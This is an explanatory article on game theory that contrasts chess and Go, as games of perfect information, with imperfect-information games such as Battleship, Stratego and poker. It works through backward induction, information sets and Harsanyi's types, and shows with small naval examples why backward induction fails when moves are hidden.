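# Extensive games with imperfect information, and how they differ from chess and Go

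## What makes chess and Go games of perfect information?

In game theory, an extensive game is a mathematical model of players who move in turn and whose choices together determine the result. It consists of a list of players, a tree of every possible sequence of moves, and a payoff for each player at every end of the tree. The game has perfect information if each player knows every earlier move whenever it is their turn. Chess and Go are the standard examples, because both players can see every move on the board. Poker has imperfect information because each player holds cards that the others cannot see. Battleship does too, because each player starts by secretly placing a fleet on a grid. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022) uses Battleship to illustrate the contrast.

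"Perfect information" refers only to knowledge of past moves. A chess player who doesn't know what the opponent intends and overlooks a mate in three still has perfect information. Games with simultaneous moves lack it, since in rock-paper-scissors neither player knows the other's choice when choosing. Some papers use "complete information" for the same property, but that phrase usually has a weaker meaning, which Magazinnik also adopts in *Extensive Form Games with Complete Information*. In this weaker sense, a game such as poker has complete information because everyone knows everyone's payoffs.

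### Trees and plans

In a small naval game, a raider hunts a convoy of six merchant ships heading for port. The convoy's commander sails north or south. The raider's captain sees which, and either strikes at once or shadows the convoy until dark. If the captain shadows the convoy, the commander sees that too, and either runs for port or scatters the ships. The commander's payoff is the number of ships that get home, and the captain's payoff is the negative of that number.

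| Commander | Captain | Commander | Ships home |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Strike | – | 2 |
| North | Shadow | Run | 5 |
| North | Shadow | Scatter | 3 |
| South | Strike | – | 4 |
| South | Shadow | Run | 1 |
| South | Shadow | Scatter | 3 |

A history, or node, is one point in the tree, fixed by all the moves made so far. This tree has eleven histories: the start, four later points at which somebody must choose, and six ends. At every end the two players' payoffs add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Game theorists call such a two-player game zero-sum. Chess is also zero-sum if a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

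A pure strategy is a complete plan, with no element of chance, that specifies one move for every history at which the player might have to choose. Magazinnik suggests imagining that you send a friend to play in your place. Your instructions are a strategy only if they tell the friend what to do in every circumstance that could arise. The captain has two such circumstances with two moves in each, and so has four pure strategies. The commander has three, also with two moves in each, and so has eight. Even a plan that begins with South must include an instruction for what to do if the convoy has gone north and the raider is shadowing it. Apt and Simon call the definition "overdefined" for this reason, but the extra instructions are useful because whether going north is a mistake depends on what would happen there.

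John Nash defined the standard notion of a solution, the equilibrium, in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950). One list of strategies, with one strategy per player, "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first list earns that player the highest possible payoff against the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a list that counters itself, so no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Nash also observed that all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the same expected payoffs, which is why one can speak of *the* value of such a game.

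### Solving from the end

Backward induction starts from the last decisions and finds an equilibrium of the convoy game with five comparisons, rather than by comparing all 32 pairs of plans.

If the convoy has gone north and the raider is shadowing it, running saves five ships and scattering saves three, so the commander runs and this history is worth 5. If the convoy has gone south instead, running saves one ship and scattering saves three, so the commander scatters and the history is worth 3. We can then replace those two decisions with the numbers 5 and 3.

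The captain, who wants the number low, comes next. After North, striking leaves 2 and shadowing leaves 5, so the captain strikes. After South, striking leaves 4 and shadowing leaves 3, so the captain shadows. The commander therefore chooses between 2 in the north and 3 in the south, and sails south. The captain shadows, the ships scatter, and three get home. The commander can't reach the best ending in the tree, five ships, because the captain would strike after North.

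In symbols, let V(h) be the number of ships that get home under best play from history h, and let ha be the history h followed by the move a. At an end, V(h) is simply the payoff. Elsewhere

V(h) = max V(ha) over all moves a, if the commander moves at h,

V(h) = min V(ha) over all moves a, if the captain moves at h.

The erasing is legitimate because, at every history, the player to move knows exactly where the game stands. Whatever remains is therefore a game in its own right, with its own start, moves and payoffs, which game theorists call a subgame. Its value depends on what can still happen, not on how the players got there, so a single number can replace it when one works out the move before. Apt and Simon prove that the procedure, run with every possible way of breaking ties, yields exactly those strategies that form an equilibrium in every subgame. Their proof uses a lemma that a whole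 plan is optimal in every subgame if no change of a single move, at a single history, would improve the result from there on.

Backward induction is stricter than Nash's definition of equilibrium. Slantchev (2008), in *Perfect Equilibria in Extensive Form Games*, explains the difference with a two-move game that the economist Reinhard Selten used in 1965. Player 1 can end the game at once, which gives each player 2. Otherwise player 2 chooses between an outcome that gives player 1 3 and player 2 1, and an outcome that gives both players nothing. Player 2 would take the 1, so under backward induction player 1 continues and gets 3. In another Nash equilibrium, player 2 plans to choose the outcome that gives both nothing, and player 1 therefore ends the game. Neither player gains by changing plans alone, but player 2 would not carry out this threat if player 1 continued, so backward induction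 rules the equilibrium out.

In chess, where the game stands depends on more than the arrangement of the pieces. It also depends on castling rights, the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, and earlier positions, all of which a history contains. A player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, or when a position occurs for the third time. At the fifth occurrence, the draw is automatic.

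Seven (2026) proves in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* that the repetition rules do not affect who can force a win. Each position from which White, say, can force a win has a highest winning count, which is the largest number of moves without a capture or pawn move at which White can still force the win. If White always plays as if the count stood that high, every further move that is neither a capture nor a pawn move leads to a position with a strictly larger highest winning count. Nobody can undo a capture or a pawn move, so a position could recur only through other moves, and its highest winning count would then have to be larger than itself, which is impossible. White therefore wins without any position occurring twice. The result does not extend to the fifty-move rule, and a different limit might change the value of chess.

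### What Zermelo and Kuhn proved

Backward induction shows that in chess either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. Textbooks call this result Zermelo's theorem. Apt and Simon pointed out in *Well-Founded Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (2021) that the three cases are mutually exclusive.

Apt and Simon first prove the result for games without draws. They label each final position with its winner and work backwards. A position with White to move is labelled White if at least one move leads to a position labelled White, and Black otherwise. Positions with Black to move are labelled the same way with the colours exchanged. Every position eventually gets a label, and the label on the opening position names the player who can force a win. To include draws, they apply this argument twice. If every draw counts as a win for Black, the argument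 shows that either White can force a win or Black can force at least a draw. If every draw counts as a win for White, it shows that either Black can force a win or White can force at least a draw. So if neither player can force a win, both can force a draw.

In Go, White usually receives compensation for moving second that includes half a point, so the score cannot be tied and one of the two players must have a forced win.

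The argument requires every game in the tree to end. *On Zermelo's theorem* (Amir and Evstigneev, 2016) argues that chess meets this requirement because a finite number of pieces and squares allows only finitely many positions, and the repetition rule limits how often each can occur. The paper treats the third occurrence of a position as an automatic draw. Under the current rules, the draw is automatic at the fifth, but the argument still holds. Go games must also end under rules that forbid recreating an earlier whole-board position.

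Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician better known for his work on set theory, published the paper behind the theorem in 1913. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated it into English and found that, contrary to textbook accounts, it does not use backward induction. Zermelo also assumed no stopping rule and counted endless play as a draw. He was most interested in how quickly a player in a winning position can win, and argued that it takes no more moves than there are positions. He reasoned that if a winning line passed through the same position twice, White could do at the first visit what White did at the second, and win sooner. Dénes König objected in 1927 that this assumes Black would also behave the same way at both visits. László Kalmár repaired the argument in a paper of 1928/29, which also states the three cases clearly. Backward induction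 seems to have been first used as a method of proof only in 1944, in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's book on game theory.

With three players, or with payoffs that are not strictly opposed, the relevant concept is equilibrium rather than a forced win. Harold Kuhn proved that every finite game of perfect information has an equilibrium in pure strategies. Apt and Simon credit a 1950 paper for this result; Etessami, in *Games of Perfect Information*, cites a 1953 paper for the stronger form, with an equilibrium in every subgame. Games without perfect information may have no equilibrium in pure strategies. For example, if two players each show a penny at the same moment, and one wins when the sides match while the other wins when they differ, then for every pair of pure strategies one player would do better by switching. Csákány (2002), in *A form of the Zermelo—von Neumann theorem under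 minimal assumptions*, notes that optimal play in a two-player zero-sum game may require mixed strategies, which are lotteries over complete plans, but that games like chess never require them.

Aumann (1960), in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information*, suggests an intuitive reason for this: players traditionally use lotteries to hide their intentions, which gains them nothing when every move is in the open. But Aumann also warned that mixing choices can help players reach an average payoff that no single outcome of the game provides. In one of his examples, player 1 can stop, which pays 2 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, or let player 2 decide which of them gets 6 and which gets nothing. Player 2 would keep the 6, so player 1 stops. Over many rounds, both would do better if player 1 continued and player 2 alternated between the two choices, for an average of 3 each. Player 2 could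 also achieve this average by flipping a coin, but secrecy is unnecessary because player 2 could just as well announce the alternation in advance.

### A value nobody knows

Chess and Go each have a value, but nobody has computed either one. Zermelo's paper ends by noting that the status of the opening position in chess was still undecided, and that chess would cease to be a game if an exact answer were found. More than a century later, Dornbusch (2026), in *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »*, reported Elon Musk's assertion that chess will one day be solved completely.

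According to *An Information Theoretic Analysis of Decision in Computer Chess* (2011), Zermelo's theorem establishes that winning or non-losing strategies exist but gives no method for finding them. The modern proof does give a method, but it takes too long to carry out. In a chess game of eighty turns, counting both sides, with thirty legal moves at each turn, the tree has 30⁸⁰ ends, or about 10¹¹⁸. In Go, the first stone can go on any of 361 points and the reply on any of the other 360, which makes 129,960 histories after two stones. Programs that outplay every human do not prove which strategies win or avoid losing, since they examine a tiny part of the tree and estimate the rest.

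A small example of Seven's shows how a move can be right or wrong without either player being able to establish it. A player chooses between a safe move worth 0 and a risky one. The opponent has a list of possible replies to the risky move, and all of them lose for the opponent except the last. Backward induction immediately selects the safe move. But a player who must examine the replies one by one, and runs out of time before reaching the last, will have seen only wins for the risky move.

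Ignorance of this sort comes from a lack of computing time, not from hidden moves. Luck alone doesn't make information imperfect either. In backgammon the dice decide which moves are available, but both players see every roll before anyone acts on it, so backgammon is a game of perfect information. To handle dice, backward induction also has to replace each roll with the average of what follows. Suppose that scattering in the south no longer saves three ships for certain, and that a die roll now decides the weather. On a one or a two, five ships get home, and otherwise two do. The average is 5 × 1/3 + 2 × 2/3 = 3, the same as before, so every earlier decision in the convoy game stays the same. But the players can no longer force a particular result, because the value is now only an average. If one player saw the roll and the other had to move without seeing it, the game would have imperfect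 information.

### A ship in plain sight

A smaller version of the naval game has a grid of just two cells, left and right. The hider places a ship in one of them, and the shooter fires a single shot. If the shot hits, the shooter scores 1 point and the hider loses 1. If it misses, neither player's score changes.

If the ship is visible on the board, the game is easy to solve. The shooter gets 1 for firing where the ship is and 0 for firing at the other side, so the best plan is to fire left after Left and right after Right. The shooter then gets 1 after either history, and the hider's choice doesn't affect the result. Apt and Simon find the same pattern when two players show their pennies in turn. The second player has four pure strategies, one of which wins whatever the first player does, and both equilibria of the game use it.

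The plan "fire where the ship is" gives the shooter one instruction for each of the two histories. If a screen hides the grid, the moves and payoffs stay the same, but the shooter can no longer follow the plan because they can't see where the ship is.

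## How does an information set describe a player who cannot see earlier moves?

The shooter behind the screen in the two-cell game still moves at one of two histories, Left or Right, but cannot tell which. Game theorists draw a dotted line around the two histories and call them an information set, meaning a set of histories that the player to move cannot tell apart. The player must therefore make the same choice at every history in the set. This leaves the shooter with two plans instead of four, "fire left" and "fire right", because the other two require different moves at histories that look the same.

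### The formal definition

An extensive game with imperfect information consists of everything in the earlier definition (players, tree and payoffs) plus one more item. For each player there is a partition of the histories at which that player moves, which means that every such history belongs to exactly one group. The groups are the player's information sets. If A(h) stands for the moves available at history h, then Leyton-Brown and Wright, in *Imperfect Information Extensive Form Games*, require that

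A(h) = A(h′) whenever h and h′ belong to the same information set.

Every history in an information set I must offer the same moves, since otherwise the player could tell the histories apart from the moves available. We can therefore write A(I) for the moves available at I. Many textbooks also require that no single play of the game pass through the same information set twice.

A pure strategy picks one move from A(I) for each of the player's information sets I, instead of one move for every history. The number of pure strategies is the product of the numbers of moves available at those sets. The University of Amsterdam's *Game Theory 2024* describes a game with imperfect information as an ordinary extensive game in which certain strategies are not permitted. In chess, every information set contains a single history, so no strategies are ruled out. Games of perfect information are therefore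 a special case of games with information sets.

An information set includes every history that is possible given the rules and what the player has seen, however unlikely. Suppose the hider has chosen left in each of the last fifty games. The shooter has good reason to fire left, but the set still includes right, because nothing the shooter has seen in this game excludes it. The probabilities that a player assigns to the histories in a set are specified separately and are called a belief.

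Information sets also describe what a player knows only at the moments when that player has to choose. *Synchronic information, knowledge and common knowledge in extensive games* (Battigalli and Bonanno, 1999) includes an example in which player 1 moves, player 2 replies without having seen the move, and player 1 moves again. After player 2 replies, somebody might or might not reveal player 1's first move to player 2, and the tree is the same either way. The difference doesn't affect player 2's choices, since player 2 has none left, but it does affect whether player 2 knows which part of the tree play has reached. It could also matter if the players could talk or bargain between moves.

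### From 1944 to Kuhn's tree

The idea goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the 1944 book that founded the field. Their formal definition used sets of complete plays and was less compact than the modern one. Kuhn based his definition on the game tree, in a short 1950 paper and a longer 1953 one, *Extensive Games and the Problem of Information*. Game theorists have mostly used his definition since. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021) describe each player's information without a tree, as the collection of events the player can recognise as having happened or not. This requires no explicit order of play.

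Von Neumann and Morgenstern's class of games was also narrower than Kuhn's. Their definition required all histories in an information set to contain the same number of moves, as Battigalli and Bonanno explain, so a player always knew how many moves had come before. Every game of perfect information satisfies this condition. Some games that violate it can be made to satisfy it with a small change, such as adding a dummy move with a single option to make a short history as long as the others in its information set.

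But Kuhn's definition also handles games that dummy moves cannot repair. Suppose an admiral tosses a coin to decide which of two captains, Ames or Brook, to ask first to go on a dangerous patrol. The admiral asks the other captain only if the first one refuses, and neither captain learns whether the other has already refused. Ames's information set contains one history with a single move, the coin toss, and another with two, the toss and Brook's refusal. Brook's set has the same shape. Dummy moves cannot fix each captain's turn at one stage of the game, because Ames's turn comes before Brook's when the coin favours Ames and after it when the coin favours Brook.

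### A naval game with three cells

Farina, Ling and colleagues (2019) use a small general version of Battleship as a test case for algorithms in *Correlation in Extensive-Form Games*. In the instance they study most closely, each player secretly places a one-cell ship on their own row of three cells. The players then take turns firing at each other's rows, starting with player 1, with at most two shots each. The game ends when a ship is hit or all four shots have missed. A player gains 1 point for sinking the other's ship and loses 2 if their own is sunk, so the game is not zero-sum.

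One can count the information sets from the rules alone, because they don't depend on the payoffs. The count below is for games in which nobody fires at the same cell twice and both players have perfect recall, meaning that they never forget their own earlier moves or anything they once knew.

| Decision | Histories | Information sets | Histories in each set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 places a ship | 1 | 1 | 1 |
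| Player 2 places a ship | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Player 1's first shot | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Player 2's first shot | 18 | 6 | 3 |
| Player 1's second shot | 36 | 18 | 2 |
| Player 2's second shot | 36 | 18 | 2 |
| Total | 103 | 47 | |

Player 1 places a ship first, at the start of the game tree. This leads to one of three histories, one for each position of the ship. Player 2 then places a ship without being able to tell which history has occurred, so the three histories form one information set.

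There are now nine histories, one for each pair of positions. Player 1 knows where their own ship is but not where player 2's is, so these histories form three information sets of three. Three shots are possible from each history. Of the resulting 27 histories, 9 are hits, which end the game, and 18 are misses.

At those 18 histories, player 2 fires for the first time. Player 2 knows which of three cells holds their own ship and which of the two empty cells player 1 fired at, so they can distinguish six situations. In each situation, player 1's ship could be in any of three cells, so the 18 histories form six information sets of three histories each.

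Player 2's shot produces 54 histories, of which 18 are hits. In the other 36, player 1 fires again, knowing where their own ship is (three possibilities), where they first fired (three) and where player 2's shot missed (two). This makes 18 information sets, each with only two histories, because player 1's first shot ruled out one cell for player 2's ship. The count for player 2's last shot is similar. The game can end in 135 ways.

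The same method reproduces figures that Farina and colleagues report for larger boards, though they do not list these counts. On a two-by-two grid with three shots each, player 1 has 4 possible placements, 16 combinations of an information set and a first shot, 144 with a second shot and 576 with a third, or 740 in all. Player 2 has 916. The paper gives 741 and 917, presumably because it includes the customary entry for a player who has not yet moved. On a three-by-two grid, the figures are about 15,000 and 47,000. With a ship two cells long and four shots each, they are 970,000 and 2.27 million.

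Information sets reduce the number of pure strategies. In the three-cell game, player 1 has four information sets with three moves each and 18 with two, which gives 3⁴ × 2¹⁸, or about 21 million, pure strategies. If player 1 could see player 2's ship, they would choose separately at ten histories with three moves each and 36 with two, which gives 3¹⁰ × 2³⁶, or about 4 × 10¹⁵, pure strategies.

Most of the 21 million plans differ only in instructions that player 1 will never need. A player who hides the ship on the left needs no instructions for what to do after hiding it on the right. Farina and colleagues use the term "reduced strategies" for the plans that remain once these redundancies are removed. Player 1 has 36 of them, which is three placements, times three first shots, times two possible second shots after each of the two ways player 2 can miss. Player 2 has 108 reduced strategies.

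### What "hit" and "miss" do to a set

Suppose player 1 has hidden a ship on the left and is about to fire for the first time. The information set contains three histories, with player 2's ship on the left, in the centre or on the right. Player 1 fires at the centre and is told whether the shot hit. After a miss, the ship must be on the left or the right, so player 1's next information set contains two histories. A hit would show that the ship is in the centre, but in the three-cell game it also ends play, so no information set follows. With larger fleets, play would continue after a hit too, and the two results would lead to separate information sets. If an umpire instead kept the result secret and let play continue, player 1 would still face all three possibilities at the next turn.

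Player 2 learns nothing from the announcement, because they know where their own ship is and so know the result as soon as player 1 names a cell. Player 2 does learn which cell player 1 chose, and can therefore distinguish histories with different targets. The shot does not exclude any position of player 1's own ship, because the rules allow player 1 to fire at any cell from any position. It might still change player 2's beliefs about where that ship is, but not the information set. For example, if player 1 tends to fire at the cell that matches their own ship's position, a shot at the centre makes a ship in the centre more likely.

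### Simultaneous moves and hidden cards

In the tree of the three-cell game, player 1 places a ship before player 2 does. The same tree also describes a game in which they place their ships at the same moment, because player 2 learns nothing from moving later. The tree could instead put player 2 first and give player 1 the information set with three nodes. The order of moves in the tree needn't match their order in time, as long as the information sets show what each player knows.

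We can write any simultaneous choice this way. In rock-paper-scissors, player 1 chooses first in the tree, and player 2 then chooses at a single information set with three histories. Leyton-Brown and Wright point out that the same construction turns any table of strategies and payoffs into an extensive game. Trees with perfect information cannot represent even the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each decide whether to betray the other without knowing the other's decision.

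The hidden move may also be a chance move, such as a deal of cards that each player sees only in part. MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) uses the example of Kuhn poker, a miniature game that Kuhn published in 1950. Each of the two players receives one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king, so there are six possible deals. Each player's card leaves two possibilities for the opponent's; a player with the queen, for example, knows only that the opponent has the jack or the king. The six histories at which player 1 first acts therefore form three information sets of two. Betting is public, so it adds no hidden moves. Each deal has four points where a player may have to act: player 1 at the start, player 2 after a check or after a bet, and player 1 again if player 2 bets after a check. In total, the game has 24 decision histories in 12 information sets of two.

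### When the players do not know each other's payoffs

The captain and the commander in the convoy game knew each other's payoffs. In a real war they might not. Suppose the raider may be short of fuel, in which case its captain loses two extra points by shadowing the convoy. A captain short of fuel would no longer shadow a convoy that had gone south, because shadowing would lose 5 points (3 for the ships that get home and 2 for the fuel), while striking would lose 4. If the commander doesn't know how much fuel the raider has, he doesn't know the captain's payoffs, and the game has incomplete information.

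Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, warned against confusing incomplete information with imperfect information. Incomplete information means not knowing all the rules of the game, including the players' payoffs and available strategies, while imperfect information means not knowing all the earlier moves, including chance moves. At the time, the literature had discussed imperfect information at length, but almost all of game theory assumed that everyone knew the rules.

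Harsanyi thought an apparent infinite regress had slowed progress. The commander's choice depends on how likely the commander thinks it is that the raider is short of fuel. The captain's choice depends on the captain's estimate of that belief, the commander's choice also depends on what the commander expects that estimate to be, and so on without end. Describing every layer would require probabilities over probabilities over probabilities.

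His solution was to add a chance move at the start. In the convoy game, this move might give the raider too little fuel with probability 1/4 and enough with probability 3/4. Only the captain sees the result, but both players know the odds. Each possible result is a "type" of captain, with its own payoffs. Everyone now knows the rules, and the only thing the commander doesn't know is an earlier move, so the game has imperfect rather than incomplete information, and information sets can describe it.

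The new tree contains two copies of the old one, one for each type, so the players make decisions at ten histories instead of five. The captain can tell all four of their own histories apart. The commander's six form three information sets of two histories each: one at the start, one after the raider has shadowed the convoy in the north, and one after it has done so in the south. The captain has looked at the gauge, but their strategy must still include instructions for both types because the commander has to consider what either type would do.

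Harsanyi's example was a market with two firms, neither of which knows the other's costs or financial resources. Ohio State University's *Bayesian Games* gives a simpler version in which nature decides whether one firm has low or high costs. Harsanyi's version has four chance events, two that determine the firms' costs and resources and two that determine how much each firm finds out about its rival. Each firm observes its own costs and what it has found out, but not the same facts about its rival. The convoy game could add a similar event, in which a spy may or may not tell the commander about the fuel. The captain would then be unsure of both the commander's next move and what the commander knows, and the tree would still need nothing beyond unseen moves by chance.

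The method depends on a strong assumption, which Harsanyi made for most of the paper, that all the players' probabilities come from one lottery whose odds everyone knows. If the commander puts the chance of low fuel at 1/4 and the captain, before looking at the gauge, would have put it at 1/2, no single lottery matches both estimates. Harsanyi extended the theory to such cases, but the simple conversion into one game with agreed odds does not work for them.

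### What Battleship, Stratego and poker hide

Full-size Battleship, Stratego and poker all have large information sets, but players hide different things in each game and reveal them in different ways. In Battleship, each player usually hides five ships on a ten-by-ten grid. In Stratego, a board game, each player has 40 pieces whose ranks face away from the opponent. In Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, each player has two private cards, and up to five shared cards are dealt face up.

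| | Battleship | Stratego | Texas hold'em |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden at the start | Where the ships are | Which piece is which | Two cards per player |
| Who chooses it | The opponent | The opponent | Chance |
| Possibilities for one opponent | Fewer than 77.4 billion | About 1.4 × 10³³ | 1,225 |
| How it comes out | Hits and misses | Fights and movements | Showdown, if there is one |

The Battleship figure comes from multiplying the numbers of possible placements for ships of length 5, 4, 3, 3 and 2, which are 120, 140, 160, 160 and 180. The true number is lower because ships can't overlap. Every shot reveals information, and the player who fires chooses how to split the information set. A miss in a corner excludes 2 of the 120 placements of the longest ship, while a miss on one of the four central cells excludes 10.

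In Stratego the opponent can see where every piece stands but not its rank. When two pieces fight, both players learn the ranks of both. Movement also reveals information, since the six bombs and the flag can't move. Before play begins, any given piece is a bomb or the flag in 7/40 of the possible arrangements, and a single step by that piece rules out all of them. In the usual rules only the eight scouts can move more than one square at a time, so a long move identifies a scout. The owner can therefore keep a piece's rank hidden by leaving it in place or moving it slowly, but this means not using its full powers.

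When a hold'em player has seen only their own two cards, a single opponent could hold any of 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 hands. The first three shared cards reduce this to 1,081, the fourth to 1,035 and the fifth to 990. Bets don't rule out any hands, because the rules allow a player to bet with any hand. Players who remain at the end show their cards, but if everyone else folds, the winner can take the money without showing anything. The losers may then never find out which history they were in.

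A poker player can work out the odds of the deal from the deck. In Battleship and Stratego, the opponent chooses the hidden arrangement, so the odds that a ship is in a given cell depend on the opponent's strategy and can't be calculated from the rules alone.

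## Why does backward induction fail when moves are hidden?

A ship hides in harbour A or harbour B, and a shooter who cannot see it has one shell. A hit in A scores 1 point, a hit in B scores 2, and a miss scores nothing. The hider loses whatever the shooter scores, so the game is zero-sum. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) uses this game without the ships, as a version of matching pennies, to show why hidden moves make games hard to solve piece by piece.

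| Shooter's score | Ship in A | Ship in B |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at A | 1 | 0 |
| Fire at B | 0 | 2 |

As in the game with two pennies, no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because in any such pair one player would do better by switching. In equilibrium, both players must therefore choose partly at random.

Let p be the probability that the hider picks A. Firing at A scores p on average, and firing at B scores 2(1 − p). If one score were larger, the shooter would always fire at that harbour and the hider would move to the other. So the two must be equal, and p = 2(1 − p) gives p = 2/3. Let q be the probability that the shooter fires at A. The hider loses q on average by picking A and 2(1 − q) by picking B. These must also be equal, so q = 2/3.

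The value of the game is 2/3 of a point. When q = 2/3, the shooter averages 2/3 wherever the ship is, and when p = 2/3, the hider loses an average of 2/3 wherever the shell lands, so neither can gain by changing strategy alone. The shooter fires mostly at the harbour where a hit is worth less, because the ship is usually there.

Backward induction does not find this solution, for four separate reasons.

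### One shot has to serve both histories

The textbook *Game Theory* (2015) describes backward induction as starting at decisions followed only by endings. The two-harbour game has two such decisions, one with the ship in A and one with it in B. The best shot is at A in the first, scoring 1, and at B in the second, scoring 2. If we replace the two decisions with these numbers, the hider prefers losing 1 to losing 2 and hides in A, so the game seems to be worth 1.

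The true value is 2/3. The calculation assumes that the shooter can follow the plan "fire where the ship is". The information set rules out this plan because the shooter can't tell the two histories apart, and neither shot is best in both.

Backward induction still works with hidden moves when the same option is best whatever the hidden move was. If the shooter also had a heavy shell that scored 2 in either harbour, they would fire it without needing to know where the ship was.

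### There is no end to start from

A shooter who can't match the shot to the history can still weigh the histories by how likely they are. If the shooter believes that the ship is in A with probability p, the best shot is worth

V(p) = max(p, 2(1 − p)).

At p = 1/2 the shooter should fire at B, for an average of 1. At p = 0.9 they should fire at A, for an average of 0.9. But p comes from the hider's strategy, not the rules, and the hider's best strategy depends on where the shooter will fire.

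Starting with a guess doesn't help. Suppose we guess that p is 1/2. The shooter then fires at B, so the hider should always choose A, which makes p equal to 1. The shooter should then fire at A, so the hider should move to B, which makes p equal to 0, and the shooter should go back to firing at B. Only when p is 2/3 can the shooter respond optimally without giving the hider a reason to change p, and we found that value by solving for both players together.

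Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2023), in *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, call this the "backward dependence problem". In chess, the value of a position depends only on how the players will continue, but when moves are hidden, it also depends on how they have been choosing moves up to that point. The paper's example is a cooperative game in which two players each choose a side of a coin, one after the other, and both win if the sides match. The second player cannot see the first player's choice. If the first player picks heads with probability p, the second player's decision is worth max(p, 1 − p), which can't be calculated without knowing p.

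### The right belief does not give the right shot

Suppose the hider had to announce p, but not the harbour, before the shooter fired. The shooter would then know what each shot was worth, and backward induction could start from V(p). The hider would choose the p that minimises V(p), and the shooter would average that minimum, 2/3. Sokota and colleagues trace this device to 2013 work by Nayyar and others on games in which all the players want the same thing, where it leads to optimal play.

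In the two-harbour game, it finds the right value and the right strategy for the hider, but it doesn't determine the shooter's strategy. When p = 2/3, firing at A scores 2/3 on average, firing at B scores 2 × 1/3 = 2/3, and any random mix of the two also scores 2/3. In a game of perfect information, such a tie is harmless because backward induction reaches an equilibrium whichever option the player chooses. Here most ways of breaking the tie are mistakes, because the real hider has not announced p and can still move the ship.

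| Chance of firing at A | Average score if ship in A | Average score if ship in B | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Always firing at A is a best response for the shooter if the hider picks A two times in three. But the hider can switch to B and lose nothing. A strategy's exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent gains against it, compared with the value of the game. Here it is 2/3, the maximum for any shooter strategy. Burch, Johanson and Bowling make the same point with rock-paper-scissors in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (2013). Always playing rock breaks even against an opponent who picks each sign a third of the time, but loses if the opponent switches to paper.

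Sokota and colleagues call this the "non-correspondence problem", because an equilibrium of the game with announcements need not correspond to an equilibrium of the original. They prove that the resulting strategies can be as exploitable as any in the game. With announcements, the player who moves later can "slack off", because the earlier player has already committed to a strategy and cannot punish them for it.

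The shooter's 2/3 came from the equation q = 2(1 − q), which sets the hider's two losses equal. So the last decision in the tree, the shooter's, has to satisfy a condition about the first. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) make the general point in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* that changing one part of a player's strategy typically changes what is best for that player both later and earlier in the game.

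The condition can even come from a branch the players did not take. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) gives an example in which only player 1 sees how a fair coin lands. Player 1 can sell the coin, gaining 50 cents if it landed heads and losing 50 cents if it landed tails. Otherwise, player 2 guesses how it landed, and player 1 wins a dollar if the guess is wrong and loses a dollar if it is right.

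If player 2 always guessed tails, player 1 would keep the coin after heads, sell it after tails, and average a gain of 25 cents. Player 2 does better by guessing heads a quarter of the time. Player 1 then gains an average of 50 cents by keeping the coin after heads and loses an average of 50 cents by keeping it after tails. Selling gives the same results, so player 1 averages zero whichever option they choose. If the two sale prices were swapped, player 2 should guess heads three quarters of the time, even though player 2 makes no guess after a sale and the payoffs for guessing haven't changed.

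### The tree has no place to cut

In the convoy game, the part of the tree that followed any history was a smaller game that we could solve first. The part of the two-harbour tree that follows A contains one decision and two endings, but it isn't a separate game, because a shooter in it would know that the ship was in A, and the real shooter doesn't know this. As Burch and colleagues put it, such a tree "cuts across information set boundaries". The two-harbour game's only subgame is the whole game, so solving the smallest subgame first means solving everything at once.

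Larger games can have the same problem. In the three-cell game, every information set after player 1's placement contains at least two histories, so no later history can start a subgame, even just before the last shot. If the players had to reveal their ships and then play another round, that round would start from a known history, so one could solve it first.

Burch and colleagues propose a wider definition of a subgame for these cases. Their subgame may start at several histories, provided that it includes every history that either player might confuse with one already in it, and everything that follows. In the two-harbour game it would start at A and B together. This subgame does not split any information set, but it has no value until its starting points are given probabilities, and those probabilities depend on the strategies used earlier in the game.

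The thesis *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains how this changes the idea of a value. The value of a chess position is one number. Solving part of a game with hidden moves requires probabilities as an input and gives a separate value for each information set a player might be in at the start of that part. The hider knows whether the ship is in A or B. If the shooter fires at A, the hider loses 1 in A and 0 in B. If the shooter fires at B, the hider loses 0 in A and 2 in B. If the shooter fires at A two times in three, the hider loses 2/3 on average in either place. When p = 2/3, the overall average loss is 2/3 in all three cases, but only in the third does the hider have no reason to switch locations.

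These separate values can also jump. If p rises from 0.66 to 0.67, the shooter's best average score falls only from 0.68 to 0.67, but the best shot switches from B to A, so the loss for a ship in A goes from 0 to 1.

### Solving each possible world and averaging

One attempted fix is to pretend that the hidden facts are visible. The player lists the possible worlds, solves each by ordinary backward induction, and chooses the move with the best average result. Perfect Information Monte Carlo does this with a random sample of worlds.

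The method fails even without an opponent. Suppose a storm has driven the ship into harbour A or B with equal probability, and a hit in either scores 1. The shooter first decides whether to attack the harbours or take an undefended prize worth 0.6, and chooses where to aim only after deciding to attack. If the shooter could see the ship in A, attacking would score 1, because the shooter would aim at A. The same is true for B, so the average is 1 and the method gives attacking a higher value than the prize. But the shooter cannot see the ship and has to guess, so attacking is worth only 0.5.

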